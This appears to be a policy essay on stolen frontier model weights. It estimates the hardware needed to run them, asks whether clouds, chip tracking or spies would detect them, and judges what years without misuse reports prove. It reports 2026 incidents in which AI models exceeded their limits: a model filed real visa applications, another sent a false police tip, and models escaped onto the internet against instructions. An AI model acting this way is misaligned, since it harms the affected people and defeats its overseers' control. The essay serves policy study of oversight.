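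The spare memory limits how many agents the server can run at once. While an agent works, the server stores intermediate results for every token the agent has read or written, to avoid calculating them again. If *N* agents each have *L* tokens of text, and each token takes up *k* bytes, the number of servers needed is about

$$\frac{N \times L \times k}{M}$$

where *M* is the usable spare memory on each server.

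If each agent has 100,000 tokens of text, about as much as a novel, and each token takes up 100 kilobytes of memory, each agent needs 10 gigabytes. The 100-kilobyte figure is plausible for a model designed to save memory but too low for many others. If other software leaves 400 gigabytes of a server's spare memory free, the server can run 40 agents, so 5,000 agents need 125 servers with 1,000 accelerators in total.

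The servers should be fast enough. To produce one token for each of the 40 agents, a server might have to read the full weights and all the stored results once, a total of 1.45 terabytes. If each accelerator reads 5 terabytes a second, eight accelerators take about 36 milliseconds. This gives each agent up to 27 tokens a second, well above reading speed, though real software would be somewhat slower.

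For the table below, assume that a server draws 14 kilowatts at full load, not counting cooling, and costs $400,000.

| Agents at once | Servers | Accelerators | Power | Cost of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 14 kilowatts | $400,000 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 200 | 350 kilowatts | $10 million |
| 5,000 | 125 | 1,000 | 1.75 megawatts | $50 million |
| 50,000 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 17.5 megawatts | $500 million |

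These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. If each agent had a million tokens of text, the thief would need ten times as many servers. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would make some answers worse, but each server would have room for about 90 agents instead of 40. Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for other programs to finish, and a well-run system could use that time to serve other agents.

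A leading closed model may be much larger than Mistral Large 4. If it were five times the size, a single copy would need four servers instead of one. Most hobbyists couldn't run that, but a company or a government could.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running one, so a company with far too few chips to train a frontier model could still have plenty to run a stolen one. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. By count, 1,000 accelerators would be 0.5 per cent of what he wanted, though the chips aren't directly comparable.

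### What clouds, chip makers and satellites can see

A thief might run the stolen model on rented servers. A cloud company knows who pays, how many accelerators they use and for how long, and it can check customers' identities before renting them large numbers of accelerators. But a customer running a stolen model would look much like one running Mistral Large 4. The cloud company normally doesn't look inside customers' machines, and many customers would leave if it did. A thief could also rent through a shell company, as MiniMax did when it set up its reselling service.

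American officials apparently find it hard to trace even the training of a famous model. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. He gave these two very different explanations for a training run that probably took thousands of chips.

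The chips themselves could report where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers in known places. The server sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity that is very hard to forge. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can therefore be no farther away than

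$$d = 100t \text{ kilometres}$$

because the signal has to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

An operator can also disconnect the chip from the internet, since a stolen model runs without a connection. The chip maker would then know that the chip had stopped responding, and might send someone to inspect it. But a chip that is where it should be can also run a stolen model. The method also can't check Huawei's chips unless Huawei takes part.

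Nvidia already does some of this voluntarily. In November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that records which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. An audit like this would find missing chips but would not detect stolen models running on them.

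Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, though accounts of the bill differ. The House committee on China said the bill would require the Commerce Department to put location checks in place, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the version a House committee passed did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepted some of their existing security practices instead. Congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package with few changes, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law in early December 2026.

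Smugglers already move enough chips to supply a thief. Erich Grunewald, who studies smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The largest would be enough for 50,000 agents on the assumptions above. Senator Mike Rounds' office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. A $100 million deal would buy 250 servers at the assumed price, enough for 10,000 agents.

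American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling restricted chips, and journalists have found such chips on open sale in Shenzhen. The public learns from these cases that chips went missing, and sometimes who bought them, but hardly ever what anyone ran on them.

Satellites are useful only for finding the largest operations. One server draws about as much power as five electric kettles and would fit in an office cupboard with enough cooling. A thousand agents would need a small server room. Five thousand would need a couple of megawatts. An electricity company would notice new demand of that size, though a factory or hospital can use as much. Running 50,000 agents would require a data centre, which analysts could probably find from its cooling equipment and power lines.

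Outsiders can hope to see hardware for tens of thousands of agents, may come across the purchase or rental of hardware for a few thousand, and will most likely miss anything smaller. Seeing a data centre would not show that it runs a stolen model, since many data centres do ordinary work. A government that already had one could switch part of it to a stolen model overnight without buying or building anything. Hardware evidence is therefore most useful against a newcomer who needs a lot of capacity quickly, but the most likely thieves are states that have had large data centres for years.

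### Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

Even if the thief never contacts a victim or buys enough chips to attract attention, intelligence services can intercept messages about the theft, recruit somebody who works with the model, or break into the machines it runs on. If they broke in, they might learn as much as a provider does from its logs.

American agencies are sometimes willing to publicly name the companies they suspect. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

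This is weak evidence that the agencies would expose a stolen model. American companies already had records of the distillation, and Anthropic had accused three of the six in February. The agencies may also have had secret sources, but they didn't need those to know that distillation was happening. They also had a practical reason to publish, because AI companies could use the warning to block more of the traffic.

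A warning about a stolen model could harm the agencies much more. If only twenty people knew that a foreign laboratory was running the model, a public statement might expose the informant among them. The agencies might prefer to keep watching and warn the developer and a few allies in private. RAND's interviews suggest that staying silent has plenty of precedent.

Defectors have less reason to keep quiet, but they are rare and often come forward late. Ken Alibek left the Soviet biological weapons programme only after it had operated for many years, whereas a stolen frontier model might be out of date within a year or two.

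Whistleblowers at the developer could reveal a theft that their employer was hiding. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks, but it exempts their reports to the state from public-records law, as it does the companies' own reports. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the employees' reports each year. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel, with an option for anonymous contact, because they thought existing legal protection was too limited.

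People on the thief's side would know more about how the model was used, and money might persuade some of them to report it. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The US Senate passed the bill in 2026, but it still needed the House's approval.

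The reward is for reporting smuggled chips, not stolen weights, though a tip about the chips could lead investigators to the weights. It would probably appeal most to someone like a salesman at a shell company in Malaysia who was worried about going to prison. An engineer at a state laboratory could in theory use the same website, but would risk much more than losing a job.

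## What the absence of misuse reports would tell the public

Suppose a year passes and nobody reports any serious misuse of a stolen model. Perhaps there was none, or perhaps outsiders never found out. How much the lack of reports should reassure the public depends mostly on how likely people were to hear about such misuse if it had happened.

### What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" in several ways. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, quotes a definition of it as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of something even worse by making people more worried about it. None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to that. AI Impacts distinguishes a warning shot from a "fire alarm", which lets everybody know that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent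 extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judges a warning by its effect on policymakers. It adds that a useful warning has to come before the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing.

The looser definition of a warning used here covers any harmful or alarming event that becomes known and could prompt precautions, even if it isn't a catastrophe. An event still counts if everyone hears about it and ignores it, so the definition separates whether the public gets a warning from whether anybody responds.

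An incident doesn't have to become known. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026 defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions nobody told it to take and, in doing so, getting around the limits its operator set. This counts as an incident whether or not it affects anyone else. A near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one. A disclosure is the act of telling someone outside the company.

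An incident can warn the public only after it is publicly reported. During tests between May and August 2026, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department visa form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. Anthropic told the State Department about these incidents on 8 October and published a report the next day.

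Misuse mostly falls outside the guidance's definition of a control incident, because a model that obeys a criminal is following its operator's instructions. If a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have an ordinary cybersecurity incident, with no control incident for anyone to report.

### From an event to a warning

Misuse can serve as a warning only after someone outside the operation notices it, someone establishes that AI did much of the work, and someone publishes the finding. People then have to believe the finding and act on it.

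The table gives invented chances for the middle steps. Each figure is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance that the public hears about a serious campaign.

| Step | Hosted model | Stolen model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the operation notices | 90% | 50% |
| Somebody establishes AI's role | 95% | 25% |
| Somebody publishes the finding | 70% | 80% |
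| All three | About 60% | 10% |

Stealing a model does not make misuse itself less likely, and may make it more likely, because the thief can remove the model's refusals. The 50 per cent figure for noticing misuse is an average over very different cases. It is probably too low for extortion and much too high for the planning stage of weapons research.

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so for more than two months the police apparently didn't know the tip came from an AI system. If the model had been running on a thief's machines, no developer would have been there to tell them, so the main loss in this example would be the ability to establish AI's role.

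Outsiders can sometimes detect AI misuse without a provider's report. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which the attacker's code changed so fast that AI was the obvious explanation. But the essay argues that finding out whether AI helped someone design a pandemic virus would be even harder than finding out where COVID-19 came from, which scientists still haven't settled. It adds that providers' records might not settle the question either, because a provider might prefer to hide what it found and a competent attacker would avoid a well-monitored hosted model.

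Publication is the one step in the table where the stolen model does slightly better than the hosted one, because security companies like to publish what they find, while providers ban many accounts without describing them. Even for hosted models, publication often depends on whether the company is willing. The Hugging Face attack apparently didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under any of the three state AI safety laws, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI also waited at least ten weeks before voluntarily disclosing a separate case, in which a model got onto the internet and posted its test results against instructions.

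Whether people would believe a report of misuse is harder to quantify. A provider can quote the attacker's requests as evidence. An analyst who has only the victim's logs can say that the attack looked automated. The developer of the suspected model may truthfully reply that it has no record of the attack, since it would have no logs from a stolen copy running on private hardware.

### How much silence lowers the chance

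If there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody carries out a serious campaign with a stolen model in a given year, then 300 of 1,000 such years would contain a campaign and 700 wouldn't. We assume for now that nobody reports a campaign that didn't happen.

If the public heard about 60 per cent of campaigns, 180 of those 300 years would produce a report and 120 would not. Of the 820 years without a report, 120, or about 15 per cent, would contain a campaign. If the public heard about only 10 per cent of campaigns, 270 of the 970 years without a report, or about 28 per cent, would contain one, so a year without a report would hardly change the original estimate.

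In general, if *p* is the chance of a campaign before anyone knows whether there will be a report, and *r* is the chance that the public would hear of it, then the chance of a campaign after a silent year is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

| Chance before the silent year | If the public hears of 90% | If the public hears of 60% | If the public hears of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
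| 30% | 4% | 15% | 28% |
| 60% | 13% | 38% | 57% |

Nobody knows how likely a campaign was to begin with, and if a campaign has only a 10 per cent chance of being reported, a year without reports should barely change anyone's estimate. Someone who began the year thinking a campaign unlikely would have little reason to change their mind by the end, as would someone who thought one probable.

The chance that misuse would be reported is just as uncertain. Someone who thinks 10 and 60 per cent equally plausible should use the average, 35 per cent, which gives about a 22 per cent chance that misuse occurred during a year without reports.

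A longer period without reports is stronger evidence that there is no misuse, but the evidence builds slowly when exposure is unlikely. Suppose the 30 per cent applies to a single campaign that would run for five years, with a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year. After five years without a report, the chance that the campaign exists is still about 20 per cent. If the yearly chance of exposure were 60 per cent, it would be under half a per cent. Even 20 per cent is probably too low, because the years aren't really independent. An operator who has stayed hidden for four years is probably good at hiding, and so less likely to be exposed in the fifth.

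False reports make silence less informative. Investigators could wrongly blame AI for an attack that people carried out by hand, or blame a stolen model when the attacker had used an open-weight one. If such reports appeared in 10 per cent of years without a campaign, and the public heard of 10 per cent of real campaigns, silence would be equally common in years with and without a campaign, so the estimate would stay at 30 per cent.

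### Why reports about hosted models could mislead

If somebody stole a frontier model, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still publish threat reports about their hosted models. Readers could easily take these reports as evidence that somebody is monitoring AI misuse in general.

Suppose criminals and spies run 100 serious operations a year on hosted models, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being publicly reported. If the most dangerous group moves its one operation to a stolen model, where the chance is 10 per cent, the expected number of reports falls from 60 to 59.5. Nobody would notice the change, although the public would be much less likely to hear about the most dangerous group.

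A reader impressed by those reports might also assume that stolen models get the same scrutiny. Using the figures above, that reader would estimate a 15 per cent chance of a hidden campaign after a year without misuse reports, but the correct estimate is 28 per cent.

Good safeguards could make an absence of misuse reports harder to interpret. If a provider finds no misuse of its strongest hosted model, the safeguards may have worked, or the people who most wanted to misuse it may be running a stolen copy.

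### A known theft, careless thieves and secret services

If a developer announced that a foreign government had copied its best model, people could take precautions before an attack. But that warning depends on the developer discovering the theft and disclosing it, and the California and New York laws require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

News of a theft should also change how people interpret a later absence of misuse reports. Someone who raised their estimate of the chance of a misuse campaign from 30 to 60 per cent on hearing the news should lower it only to 57 per cent after a year without reports, if the public hears of 10 per cent of campaigns. But the public might focus on who stole the model instead. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that when a foreign rival uses AI in an attack, people are likely to direct their anger at the rival and not at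 AI development. In his letters to the AI companies, Ro Khanna already describes theft by China as a threat to the American lead.

The earlier cases show that thieves make mistakes, and even a careful one may eventually be exposed. But if the chance of exposure were 10 per cent each year, it would take seven years for exposure to become more likely than not. By then the stolen model would be badly out of date and its operator would have had years to use it. Late exposure might still help prosecutors, but it would be of little use as a warning.

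A more serious objection is that governments could act against a stolen model without telling the public. In the United States, Jay Clayton is in a position to compare company reports with secret intelligence. He is both director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that President Trump set up on 4 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

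Public silence therefore doesn't prove that nobody is responding. But some precautions, such as new laws, need support from people who don't see secret intelligence. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 September, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many AI agent incidents happen, because companies may never report many of them publicly. If a government is running the stolen model, its own public can hardly rely on it for a warning.

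### What followed the disclosures of 2026

Losing published reports matters less if they rarely change anything. The disclosures of July to September 2026 are a useful test of whether they do, although the events that drew the biggest reactions were accidents during testing, not malicious misuse.

OpenAI's training pause in September was the most direct response, but its immediate cause was a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, not publicity. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security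 concerns*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the company's second pause in three months.

OpenAI could react this quickly because the model was running on its own systems. It had also been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack, and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer couldn't react as quickly to a stolen copy's activity, or review that activity later and notify the organisations affected.

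Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The two representatives cited the attack, but FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Lieu's announcement also mentioned the Trump administration's use of export controls against two Anthropic models.

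The bill might not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November. A company's kill switch also wouldn't stop a copy that somebody else was running.

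The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight of frontier AI, grew out of a June draft, so the attack can't have inspired it. But the attack did influence what people wanted to add. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for language on containing models because of the attack. By November, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats had also won both houses of Congress by then, which gave her another reason to ask for more.

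Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 10 September, with 16 questions due by 1 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The attack was clearly a cause, but the investigation began seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and only two days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over safety. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* describes lawmakers as responding to both events.

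The clearest case of a disclosure leading to a government demand comes from the White House, though it concerns the visa applications disclosed in October. Within a day of hearing from Anthropic, the Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. The headline of Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, links the two events, but "mandate" may be too strong a word. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called reporting an obligation but specified no penalties. Eight days later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering.

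| Response in 2026 | Evidence that the incidents caused it | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI said a model's escape led to it | OpenAI acted on its own monitoring |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack | They had other reasons, and it might not cover that attack |
| Hawley's investigation | The attack was its subject | Coxon had just resigned |
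| White House accord with AI companies | It followed a summer of incidents | The administration already favoured voluntary commitments in June |
| White House reporting demand | It came within a day of Anthropic's disclosure | No penalties |
| Federal guidance on control incidents | It came a week after that demand | Guidance like this usually takes longer than a week to write |

By early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills circulating in Congress but no consensus on what a final law should contain. So the disclosures have prompted a lot of activity but no binding federal rule on frontier AI yet.

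The dates also show why identifying the model matters. Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown model five days before OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, and the reactions in Congress described here all came after that admission. Five days is too short a gap to prove much, but a senator can't send 16 questions to the developer of an unknown model. If a thief had been running the model, the public might never have learned more than Hugging Face announced.

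### Whether to wait for a warning shot

The AI researcher Nate Soares advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy after COVID-19, as practice. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) says the results were close to nothing. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments kept funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. He argues that this research should have been easy to stop because hardly anybody profits from it. He expects governments to do even worse with AI, because companies have enormous sums at stake and the danger is more abstract.

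Several people who replied to Soares thought he was drawing too much from one example. Governments took strong action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also acted before any disaster when they prepared for the Y2K computer bug and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so even a response as good as the one to Y2K wouldn't be enough. Another commenter suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading companies to slow down, perhaps for a couple of years, without any change in policy. OpenAI did pause in 2026, but only for 11 days.

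Much of this disagreement is about what would count as success. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls for an immediate halt to developing more capable general AI, and concludes it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. By that standard, a rule requiring companies to report incidents would be a failure. Hoefer's aim is more modest, and he sees such reports as valuable in themselves. A single strange event is easy to dismiss, but a collection of incidents and near misses can show which safeguards keep failing.

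In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore objects to hoping for disasters at all. Elmore writes that "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone", because people need to understand the danger before an event to draw the right lesson from it. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about such events, since they can make the worries of AI safety specialists understandable to many more people. But its case also depends on preparation. If the response could go well or badly, people with a plan ready may be able to influence the outcome.

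The bills of 2026 give this some support. The FRONTIER Act was already in draft, so lawmakers could add new ideas about containment and reporting to it, while the bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure had definitions that might not cover the attack that prompted it. Preparing for stolen weights would have to include a duty to report a theft before anyone is hurt. Passing that law after a theft would help only if someone had already chosen to reveal the theft.
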